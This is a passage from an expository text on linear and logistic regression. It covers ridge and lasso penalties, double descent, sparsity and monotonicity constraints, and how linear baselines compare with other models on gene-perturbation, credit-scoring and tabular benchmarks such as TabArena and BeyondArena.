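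Here Y is the outcome, coded as +1 or −1, and X is the features' combined contribution to the log-odds, rescaled to a standard normal variable. Z is a separate standard normal variable, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If there is no signal and the two outcomes are equally common, the expression in brackets is symmetric around zero, so its squared positive part averages ½(t₀² + t₁² + 1). This average is smallest when t₀ and t₁ are zero, which gives h = 1/2, in agreement with Cover.

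The boundary falls when one outcome is rarer. If 90% of cases are positive and the features carry no signal, the boundary is at p/n = 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run with p/n below 0.24 and in none with p/n above 0.28. A stronger signal also lowers the boundary, because the two classes overlap less. So separation may mean that the features are very informative, or just that there are many of them. Even below the boundary, coefficients tend to be too large, and their p-values become unreliable.

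### What ridge and lasso penalties do

The usual remedy for both problems is to penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, minimises

RSS + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

while the lasso penalises absolute values instead of squares. In logistic regression, the negative log-likelihood takes the place of RSS, as *Semiparametric Regression for Dual Population Mortality* (2019) sets out. Modellers normally rescale the features to equal variance first. Otherwise, switching from metres to millimetres would change the predictions.

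For linear regression, the ridge solution is β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λ to the diagonal of XᵀX makes the matrix invertible, so the coefficients are unique even if p exceeds n.

The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which introduces bias, but it also makes them vary less from sample to sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the average squared error of the ridge coefficients as

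λ² Σᵢ θᵢ²/(dᵢ + λ)² + σ² Σᵢ dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ)²

where the first sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The index i runs over combinations of features that are uncorrelated in the training data. For each one, θᵢ is its true coefficient and dᵢ measures how much it varies across the training examples. Here are two combinations with a true coefficient of 0.5, a noise variance of 1 and λ = 4:

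| Variation dᵢ | Least-squares error | Ridge squared bias | Ridge variance | Ridge total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Ridge multiplies each least-squares estimate by dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ), which is 0.96 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. It therefore has little effect on precise estimates and shrinks imprecise ones by most of their size. Ridge helps most when p approaches n, because some combinations of features then hardly vary in the training data, and least squares estimates their coefficients very imprecisely.

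This improvement depends on the true coefficients being fairly small. If the true coefficient in the second row were 5 instead of 0.5, the same penalty would raise the error from 1 to about 16. So ridge can beat least squares in practice without contradicting Mourtada's theorem, which allows coefficients of any size.

In practice, modellers choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They do this for several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest average error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for ridge regression in large samples, this works as well as knowing the best λ in advance.

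The lasso reduces estimation error by shrinking coefficients and setting some to zero, whereas ridge coefficients shrink but, as *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) notes, never reach exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. The lasso tends to predict better when a few features have large effects, and ridge when many have small ones. If only k features matter and they aren't too strongly correlated with the rest, the lasso's estimation error is roughly proportional to σ²k log(p)/n. Going from 1,000 candidate features to a million then only doubles the error.

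Penalties also prevent infinite coefficients. For the four patients, a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 gives a coefficient of about 1.85, and so a probability of 0.86 for someone whose blood pressure is 1 unit above average. A larger coefficient would improve the likelihood, but by less than it would add to the penalty. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) studies a penalty that amounts to adjusting the outcomes. In its simplest form, it might replace each 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05, so that infinite coefficients no longer give the best fit.

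The bias from a penalty matters less if the model only has to classify. Halving every coefficient, including the intercept, moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0.5 but never across it, so with a threshold of 0.5 the predicted classes stay the same. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) likewise concludes that bias hurts classifiers less than models that predict a quantity.

### Why error can fall again when p exceeds n

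Once p exceeds n and least squares no longer has a unique solution, a common choice is the set of coefficients that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest sum of squares. This set is also the limit of ridge regression as λ approaches zero. For uncorrelated Gaussian features with variance one, Belkin and colleagues show that its error beyond the noise is

(1 − n/p) Σⱼ βⱼ² + σ² × n / (p − n − 1)

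The second term shrinks as p grows because the model can fit the same noise with smaller coefficients, which add less error to new predictions. The first term grows because n examples can determine the coefficients in only n of the p directions. As a result, a plot of error against p can fall, rise to a peak near p = n and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

The next table again uses 1,000 examples, with features that account for half the variance of the outcome. Predicting the average outcome for every example would score 1.00.

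| Features | Least squares (smallest coefficients if p > n) | Ridge with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 900 | 9.09 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The ridge column uses a large-sample approximation, (√(1 + 4γ²) − 1)/(2γ) with γ = p/n. Least squares improves again after the peak, but only to the level of a model that ignores the features and predicts the average. Ridge has no peak and beats that model throughout, although its advantage shrinks as the same total signal spreads over more features.

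With less noise, the second descent can be worthwhile. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 40 training examples and 100 features, in which the true weighted sum has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.04. Using no features gives a total error of 1.04, using up to 38 randomly chosen features raises it, and using all 100 lowers it to 0.67. But if the true coefficients were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and someone knew their order, least squares on the 14 most important features would have an error of about 0.12, much lower than with all 100.

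Hastie and colleagues also describe a case where the error continues to fall as p grows. If all the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables, each additional feature helps average out the measurement noise.

### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

Biologists can perturb cells by raising or lowering the activity of a chosen gene, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in the same cells. Several research groups have trained deep networks on millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the effects of perturbations that nobody has tried. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five of these networks and two other deep models with simple linear models.

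The first task was to predict the effect of perturbing two genes at once. The data covered perturbations of 100 single genes and 124 pairs, with activity levels for 19,264 genes in each case. The researchers trained the deep models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the other half. The simplest serious baseline added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and used no data on pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

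One reason is that interactions were rare. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene (about 4%) differed detectably from the sum of the two effects. The networks could in principle have predicted these exceptions, which the sum cannot, but none did so better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. The linear model described each measured gene with ten numbers and each perturbed gene with ten more, and connected them through a 10 × 10 table of coefficients fitted with a small ridge penalty. No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even a prediction that simply averaged the training perturbations. The thousands of genes are outputs here, so the model differs slightly from a weighted sum of thousands of features. It did well with high-dimensional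 data by compressing it first, which left few coefficients to estimate.

Miller and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the error measures were at fault, because common ones, including mean squared error, often fail to distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. Across 14 datasets, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines on measures that did distinguish them. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) respond in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that every measure has drawbacks. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out the genes for which "no change" is the right answer.

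Part of this dispute is about bias and variance. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to another benchmark, shows that when a perturbation has an effect that is small compared with the estimation error, a model predicting no effect can have a lower squared error than the true model with estimated coefficients. A low squared error therefore doesn't prove that a baseline has captured any biology.

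*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) partly reconciles the two sides. Simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of its evaluations and made little progress on another 30%. Deep models did better on the hard ones, where they correctly identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Overall averages hide this advantage because most test sets are mostly easy perturbations.

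Linear methods remain competitive on some versions of the problem. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) predict the effects of perturbations in cell types absent from training. Their linear model outperforms existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. When only ten perturbations are available for the new cells, they start from the average response in other cells and use ridge regression to fit a correction. The penalty pulls predictions towards that average rather than zero, which is a better default when similar data exist. But success on one dataset may not carry over to another. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a linear model that was competitive on one large dataset but no better than random at telling perturbations apart on another.

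### Many features in total or many per example

An unpenalised linear model has a large estimation error when the ratio of features to examples is high, especially when p is close to n. A large number of features does not by itself cause this error. The least-squares formula gives an estimation error of only 0.001σ² for 10,000 features and 10 million examples, but 4.4σ² for 40 features and 50 examples.

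With a penalty, accuracy depends less on the ratio of features to examples and more on how the features relate to the outcome and to each other. A linear model can still work with far more features than examples if only a few features matter, or if all of them measure the same few underlying variables. It works least well when thousands of unrelated features each contribute a little, because any penalty that removes much variance also removes signal.

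## Limits on size, sparsity and direction of effect

Modellers usually add a ridge or lasso penalty to improve predictions. They also restrict models to suit the people who read them. A doctor may want ten risk factors instead of a thousand, and a bank supervisor may expect predicted risk to rise with debt. How much approximation error these restrictions cause depends on the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

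### Choosing the best k features

The most direct way to make a model sparse is to cap the number of features at k. Best subset selection finds the weighted sum with the smallest RSS among those with at most k nonzero coefficients.

This is hard to compute because there are so many subsets. With 100 features (p) and a cap of eight (k), there are about 186 billion subsets of exactly eight features. According to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017), statisticians long believed that nobody could solve the problem for more than thirty-odd features.

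Modern solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking every subset of features. The solver includes some features and excludes others, then calculates a lower bound on the error of the whole group of models consistent with those choices. If the bound is higher than the error of the best model found so far, the solver discards the group. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (2020) reports solving a linear regression problem with a million features in around three hours. Logistic regression is harder, and Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, put its limit at hundreds of features. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process many groups at once on a graphics processor, which speeds up the search for both kinds of model, by a factor of ten to a hundred on some problems.

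The lasso is a much cheaper substitute, which limits the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of counting them. The difference is easiest to see with uncorrelated features of equal variance:

| Feature | Least squares | Best two features | Lasso with two features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

To remove feature C, the lasso has to subtract 1.5 from every coefficient, and feature B loses three quarters of its effect. Keeping only a few features therefore requires heavy shrinkage. If the modeller instead chooses the penalty by prediction error, the lasso tends to keep extra features, because a penalty large enough to remove them would shrink the useful coefficients too much.

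Justin and colleagues found a large gap between exact selection and the lasso on crime data covering 1,993 American cities and 100 features. Least squares on all the features had an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain) of 0.84, and exact selection reached 0.81 with four features. The lasso, tuned to keep four features, reached only 0.25, and one of its coefficients was 0.0003. A few features evidently explain most of the variance that all 100 can, so limiting the model to four loses little accuracy here. The lasso also chose different features from exact selection, so shrinkage may not explain its whole loss. Refitting the lasso's four features by least squares would have shown how much of the loss came from shrinkage.

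But exact selection doesn't always predict better. Suppose that none of 100 uncorrelated features is related to the outcome and that k is 1. Best subset selection picks the feature with the largest estimated coefficient, typically about 2.7 standard errors from zero, and doesn't shrink it. The squared error of that coefficient is about seven times what it would be for a feature chosen in advance. A suitable lasso penalty would shrink most of this false effect away. The search also invalidates the usual p-value for the selected feature.

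Hastie and colleagues compared exact selection with the lasso in simulations with 10 to 1,000 features. In most of the simulations, only five or ten features mattered. With 100 examples and 10 features, exact selection overtook the lasso once the true weighted sum could explain about 55% of the variance. With 500 examples and 100 features, it did so at about 30%. They consider 20% more typical of noisy observational data, so the lasso would often have the advantage there. With 1,000 features and at most 100 examples, in many cases exact selection never overtook the lasso, but its solver had only three minutes per subset size and may not have found the best subsets.

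The relaxed lasso performed best overall. It refits the features selected by the lasso using least squares, then takes a weighted average of the lasso and least-squares coefficients, with the weight chosen on separate validation data. It can therefore keep the lasso's shrinkage when the signal is weak and undo it when the signal is strong. It took less than 25 milliseconds to fit in every setting, while exact selection took around two hours for each set of 50 subset sizes. These results give little reason to prefer exact selection for prediction. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) also treats the relaxed lasso as a crucial benchmark.

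### Which of several correlated features to keep

The lasso's choice of features can also be arbitrary. If two features are identical and their coefficients must add up to 2, the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions. They also have the same lasso penalty, because their absolute values sum to 2 in each case. The ridge penalty is lower for (1, 1) than for the other two, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². If the two features differ by a little measurement noise, which one the lasso keeps depends on chance variation in the sample.

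Faletto and Bien (2022) prove this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. The outcome depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on an observed feature. The analyst has two equally good noisy measurements of the hidden variable. In large samples with little measurement noise, the lasso is equally likely to select either measurement first. It then tends to add the weaker feature before the second measurement, because the second measurement adds little information to the first.

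This does limited damage to predictions, but it makes the list of features unstable. Stability selection, a common check, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected most often. But the lasso can select different correlated features in different halves, so each one is selected less often. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 examples with ten measurements of one hidden variable, ten features with weaker effects and 80 irrelevant ones. Each of the ten measurements was a better single predictor than any other feature, yet the lasso selected them less often than many of the weak features. Counting how often the lasso selects any member of the correlated group avoids this problem.

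Keeping only one of several measurements loses information even when they are near-duplicates. Each measurement in that simulation has a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, so it captures 81% of the variable's variance. The average of all ten captures about 98%, because their errors partly cancel.

Correlated features are not always interchangeable. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) points out that the lasso may be unable to distinguish relevant features from an irrelevant one that is highly correlated with them. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) notes that a correlation may exist only in the sample at hand, for example because of biased sampling. Dropping one of the features then looks harmless in the training data but can make predictions worse on other data.

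Exact selection can also be unstable when features are strongly correlated, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gao and Aragam (2025), in *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence*, show that in theory it needs an optimal number of examples to identify the relevant features, and that no efficient algorithm can match it under standard assumptions about computation. But if two features are nearly identical, even an optimal method needs a lot of data to tell them apart. A more modest option is to report all the good subsets. Liu and Lodi extend their solver to collect every subset of k features whose error is close to the best, which shows when several different subsets predict about equally well.

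### When many features each matter a little

A cap on the number of features reduces accuracy most when the signal is spread across many of them. Suppose 100 independent features contribute equally to an R² of 0.5. Each adds 0.005, so the best model with any ten of them reaches 0.05, and reaching 0.4 takes 80 features.

The next table shows the expected R² on new cases if the features are also Gaussian, calculated from the earlier error formulas for least squares and ridge regression. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average outcome.

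| Model | 150 examples | 1,000 examples | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features chosen in advance, least squares | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All 100 features, least squares | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| All 100 features, ridge with the best λ | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With 150 examples, ridge regression does far better than both the ten-feature model and least squares on all 100 features, because it reduces estimation error without discarding 90% of the signal. The ten-feature model also beats least squares by a wide margin, so someone who compared only those two might wrongly conclude that the problem is sparse.

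Human height resembles this example, although its effects are not equal. Geneticists predict height with a weighted sum of genetic variants, and the share of variance explained has grown with the number of variants. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three genome-wide studies found 54 relevant locations in the genome, which explained only about 5% of the variation. A score with 3,198 variants explained 31.6% in *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*. With 12,111 variants, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* reached 40% in people of European ancestry, but only about 10–20% in other populations. The 40% figure averages about 0.003% per variant, so a short list of variants could not explain nearly as much.

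It is often unclear in advance whether a dataset is more like the crime data or more like height. An earlier analysis of six economic prediction problems favoured models with many small coefficients in five of them, but *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) questions how much this result depended on the analysts' assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, reports that sparse models can match or beat complex ones if an algorithm finds the best sparse model instead of an approximation. This may well hold for many tabular datasets, but it cannot hold for all of them, since even a perfect search would leave the ten-feature model above at 0.05.

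### Accuracy at different sizes in an asthma study

Fitting models of many sizes is one way to measure how much a cap on model size reduces accuracy. Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, using daily asthma visits to a children's hospital and its affiliates in coastal Virginia. They predicted the number of visits from each of 42 zip codes, using air pollution, weather, Covid cases, neighbourhood conditions and the calendar. They tested each model on zip codes left out of its training data.

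Their baseline was a Poisson regression, in which a weighted sum predicts the logarithm of the expected number of visits. They built a library of 83 terms that also included squares and products of pairs of features. Their algorithm fits all the terms, drops those with coefficients below a threshold, and repeats. They tried 25 thresholds, and higher thresholds give shorter equations.

| Model | Parameters | R² | Average error in daily visits |
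|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression | 28 | 0.270 | 2.94 |
| Terms selected from the library | about 45 | 0.399 | 2.64 |
| Neural network | about 73,000 | 0.645 | 2.04 |

Equations with fewer than ten terms predicted worse than the baseline. Accuracy rose as the threshold fell and the equations grew longer, but the gains flattened near 40 terms. The chosen equation is more accurate than the plain regression, but it is longer, and some of its terms are products, which are harder to read.

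Dropping small coefficients is a shortcut, so the algorithm may have missed the best nine-term equation. But the nine-term cap is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.399 and 0.645, because adding more terms from the library had nearly stopped helping. Colen and colleagues think the network captures relationships more complex than squares and pairwise products.

### How a limit on size affects decision trees

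A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each path ends in a leaf, which gives a prediction. Trees with few leaves are easy to read, but some simple rules need an enormous number of leaves.

The standard example is parity, the earlier rule that the outcome is 1 if an odd number of features equal 1, now with k features instead of three. If a path reached its leaf without testing one of the features, flipping that feature would change the correct answer, but the case would still reach the same leaf and get the same prediction. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* concludes from this argument that every path must test all k features. A tree with k yes-or-no questions on every path has 2ᵏ leaves, or 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

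Smaller trees do little better than guessing here. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely, a leaf reached without testing every feature is right exactly half the time. With ten features, a tree with 16 leaves can have at most eight that are reached by testing all ten, so it classifies at most 50.4% of cases correctly.

Parity is itself a simple rule. If we recode each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the product of all k features is −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 when it is even. A linear model with this product as its only feature gets every case right. So the size of a model depends on the features it is built from as well as on the rule it has to represent.

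The comparison can also favour linear models. A linear regression can represent the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ with k coefficients. An exact tree needs 2ᵏ leaves, because here too flipping any feature changes the output. A smaller tree can approximate the sum, but its accuracy improves slowly as leaves are added. If the 100 features in the equal-effects example were independent coin flips, a tree that tested ten of them on every path would have 1,024 leaves and an R² of 0.05.

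Some methods restrict the coefficients themselves. Hospitals use risk scores, in which each answer on a short form earns a few points and the total indicates a patient's risk. Justin and colleagues describe how to fit these scores as sparse logistic regressions whose coefficients must be small whole numbers, so that anyone can add them by hand. Two risk factors with somewhat different effects may then have to get the same number of points.

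Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that a model's total size is often the wrong thing to restrict. Someone refused a loan cares about what decided their own application, not about the other features in the model. For each decision, they count the fewest features that would have to change to values typical of the opposite class to reverse it. For an applicant with many missed payments, the count might be one, even if the model has dozens of features. They also give training methods that lower this count without reducing accuracy. But the count depends on which values are considered typical. For one applicant in a FICO dataset, it ranged from one to three.

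### Why a linear term cannot bend back

If the outcome falls and then rises as a feature increases, the feature's single coefficient averages over the two parts. With one feature, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If y = x² and x is symmetric around zero, the covariance is the average of x³, which is zero, so the slope is zero even though x determines y completely.

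Five points are enough to show this, and to compare the line with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | |
| Best straight line | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best curve that never falls | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.36 |

The same happens in logistic regression if a feature's distribution is symmetric and the probability of an event is symmetric around the same midpoint. Adding x² as a feature solves the problem, as it did in the earlier simulation.

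Without perfect symmetry, the failure is harder to notice. Suppose risk is proportional to (age − 40)², so that it is lowest at 40. A line fitted to a sample spread evenly from 20 to 60 has a slope of zero, but if the sample is spread evenly from 30 to 70, the slope is positive and the line explains about 79% of the variance. Despite this apparently good fit, the line predicts the lowest risk for 30-year-olds, whose risk is actually higher than that of 40-year-olds.

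### Sign constraints on flexible models

A linear regression is already monotone in each feature, so a sign constraint on one feature matters only if the fitted coefficient has the wrong sign. The constrained coefficient is then zero, which is the same as dropping the feature.

A sign constraint leaves a flexible model more freedom than a linear one. The effect of income on default risk can be steep for poor applicants and flat for rich ones, provided it never reverses. Some interactions are possible too. A missed payment may matter more for an applicant with large debts, but it can't raise the risk for one applicant and lower it for another, which rules out exclusive-or.

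Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints reduce predictive performance in credit scoring. The models used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, as explainable boosting machines do, but lets each tree combine several features. Koklev trained them with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five public datasets. Each comparison was between a constrained and an unconstrained model with the same features, training cases and range of settings. Koklev used economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data to decide which features to constrain and in which direction.

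The benchmark's two main measures were AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random defaulter than for a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The performance losses below are percentages of the unconstrained model's score, averaged over the three libraries.

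| Dataset | Training cases | Features | Constrained | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 8 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 20 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 23 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 64 | 41 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

For individual libraries, the loss in AUC ranged from about zero to 2.9%. AUC rose by 0.5% for one library, but this gain was statistically uncertain. A 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87.

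The Polish data on companies' financial ratios are the clear exception. The Brier score was 12.9% worse there, a much bigger loss than in AUC. Koklev attributes this to constraining many features with a moderate amount of data. Some of the constraints may also have been wrong, because each one applies with all other features held fixed, and financial ratios overlap heavily. Higher profits may go with fewer bankruptcies overall, but the effect of one profit ratio could reverse among companies that match on the other 63 ratios.

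A further test gives some support to this explanation. Koklev trained XGBoost models with every constraint deliberately reversed, so higher income, for example, had to mean higher risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. On the Polish data, the loss was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed constraints as with the supposedly correct ones. If all 41 original directions had been right and important, one would expect a much bigger difference.

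These figures measure only the accuracy lost by adding constraints to boosting, not the accuracy lost by replacing boosting with logistic regression, which restricts the model much more.

### When a correct constraint helps

If the true effect is monotone, a monotonicity constraint in the correct direction excludes only wrong models. The constraint adds no approximation error when the best available model already satisfies it, and it can reduce estimation error by removing dips and reversals caused by noise.

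The benefit is easy to calculate for a single coefficient. Suppose the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, and the modeller replaces every negative estimate with zero. The table compares the average squared error with and without this rule.

| True coefficient, in standard errors | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with the constraint ÷ error without it | 9.00 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

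Constraining a coefficient to be nonnegative helps when its true value is zero, or positive but small compared with its standard error, because the unconstrained estimate is then often negative. The constraint makes almost no difference when the true value is three standard errors above zero, because the estimate is then almost always positive. More data therefore reduce the benefit of a correct constraint. They also make a wrong constraint relatively more harmful, because the unconstrained estimate keeps improving while the constrained one stays at zero.

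The credit results broadly fit this pattern. On the two largest datasets, the intended constraints made almost no difference to the AUC, while the reversed ones did the most damage. The strongest sign of a benefit is on German Credit, which had only 700 training cases. The constrained CatBoost model had a slightly better AUC and Brier score there, but with 300 test cases, both differences could easily be chance.

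Koklev recommends leaving a feature unconstrained when the direction of its effect is uncertain. Age is an example because its effect on default risk is often U-shaped. A boosting model without a constraint on age can fit that shape, but a logistic regression needs an added term such as age squared.

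## How large the accuracy gap is in practice

TabArena and BeyondArena, two large benchmarks for tabular data, run many models on many real datasets under the same rules. Both include linear and logistic regression as a baseline. As of late 2026, that baseline is near the bottom of both rankings, but its disadvantage varies widely between datasets and does not simply grow with the number of features.

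### TabArena and BeyondArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, with 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Each has between 500 and 250,000 training examples. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and allows from 100 to a million training examples. It also includes tasks where the test cases come from a later period than the training data, or from groups (such as hospitals) that are absent from it. BeyondArena contains 49 of TabArena's 51 datasets, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence.

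Both rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Every dataset counts as a match between each pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Ratings can only be compared within one leaderboard. On TabArena, a default random forest is set at 1,000 points, while on BeyondArena the 1,000-point model is default XGBoost, a gradient boosting library.

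*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the TabArena and BeyondArena leaderboards as they stood in October 2026. Most conventional models appear three times: with default settings, with tuned settings, and as an average of several tuned versions. Of the linear baseline's versions, the averaged one did best, scoring 988 on TabArena (94th of 99 entries) and 908 on BeyondArena (37th of 41).

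On BeyondArena, the averaged version of LightGBM, another boosting library, scored 1,150, which is 242 points above the linear baseline. These scores imply that the linear baseline would beat it on about 20% of datasets and would beat TabPFN-3.5, which scored 1,377, on about 6%.

TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. For a new dataset, it takes both the training examples and the cases to predict as input, so there are no new coefficients to fit. Tabular foundation models hold the top ten places on both leaderboards.

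### Regression and classification

The overall ratings don't show the large difference between the two kinds of task. Both benchmarks include a random forest with default settings, so we can compare the linear baseline (the averaged version) with the same model in each.

| Benchmark and task | Datasets | Linear baseline | Random forest | Chance that the linear baseline wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
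| TabArena, regression | 13 | 435 | 1,000 | 4% |
| TabArena, classification | 38 | 1,070 | 1,000 | 60% |
| BeyondArena, regression | 44 | 793 | 830 | 45% |
| BeyondArena, classification | 98 | 949 | 889 | 58% |

Tuned logistic regression is slightly more likely than not to beat an untuned random forest. Linear regression is more likely to lose, and on TabArena it almost always does.

The scoring rules probably explain some of this. For two-class problems, both benchmarks use AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose default risk falls steeply with income at first and then levels off. With income as the only feature, a logistic regression would get the shape of this curve wrong, but it would still rank the applicants correctly and lose no AUC. For regression, the benchmarks use root mean squared error, which does penalise the wrong shape.

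The 4% on TabArena is somewhat uncertain because it comes from only 13 datasets. BeyondArena also replaces the price with its logarithm in some price-prediction tasks, including ones taken from TabArena. This suits linear regression because an extra bedroom, for example, tends to raise the price of a house by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The change may be one reason linear regression does so much better on BeyondArena.

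Elo counts a tiny win the same as a huge one, so the benchmarks also report improvability, which is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's error, averaged over datasets. On BeyondArena, the linear baseline's improvability is 24.5% for regression and 31.0% for classification, compared with 7.9% and 21.6% for LightGBM.

Cutting root mean squared error by 24.5% cuts squared error by 43%. For a two-class task, the error is 1 − AUC, so if logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 and an improvability of 31%, the best model has an AUC of about 0.93. These figures somewhat overstate what a user could gain by switching models, because the best model varies by dataset and isn't known in advance.

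The linear baseline's performance also varies more between datasets than its rating suggests. In the original BeyondArena comparison of 27 entries, its three versions together came first on about 6 of the 142 datasets, while the three versions of random forest came first on only about 2, despite having higher ratings. A linear model seems to be either close to the right model for a dataset or far from it.

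Even the default leaderboard entries average the predictions of several models, each fitted to a different part of the training data. An average of linear regressions is another linear regression, but an average of probabilities from several logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression. A single model with readable coefficients could be a little less accurate than the leaderboard scores.

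### What happens when there are many features

In BeyondArena, 51 datasets are high-dimensional, meaning they have more than 100 columns after preprocessing, and 91 are not. *Beyond IID* found that a tuned neural network, RealMLP, ranked best on the high-dimensional datasets, while a foundation model, TabICLv2, ranked best on the rest. Foundation models have since improved on high-dimensional data, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports particularly strong results there.

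But about 35% of the wide datasets in BeyondArena have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 4% of the narrower ones. After the researchers controlled for size and other properties, high dimensionality had no significant effect on how well the best foundation model ranked. A comparison of linear models on wide and narrow datasets would be just as hard to interpret, because the number of rows could also affect the results.

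Results on individual datasets are more informative. Here are four two-class tasks from BeyondArena, with tuned settings for both logistic regression and CatBoost, a third boosting library:

| Task | Examples | Features | Logistic regression AUC | CatBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee access requests | 32,769 | 9 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | 19 | 0.825 | 0.924 |
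| Shoppers who buy again | 160,057 | 111 | 0.624 | 0.644 |
| Credit card default | 1,249,605 | 189 | 0.939 | 0.944 |

The gap is largest on a dataset with 19 features and smallest on one with 189. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, but these results fit the idea that the shape of the relationship matters more than the number of features. The credit card data have thousands of examples per feature, so estimation error should be negligible, and a weighted sum evidently has little approximation error. Whether a customer leaves probably depends on thresholds or interactions that a weighted sum misses.

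Logistic regression did much worse than CatBoost on a dataset with 136 features and only 1,212 examples. The task is to choose the best of 11 algorithms for solving a logic problem. BeyondArena scores it by log-loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class), so lower is better. Tuned logistic regression scored 3.06 and CatBoost 2.25. Giving every class a probability of 1/11 would score log 11, or 2.40, which is better than logistic regression did.

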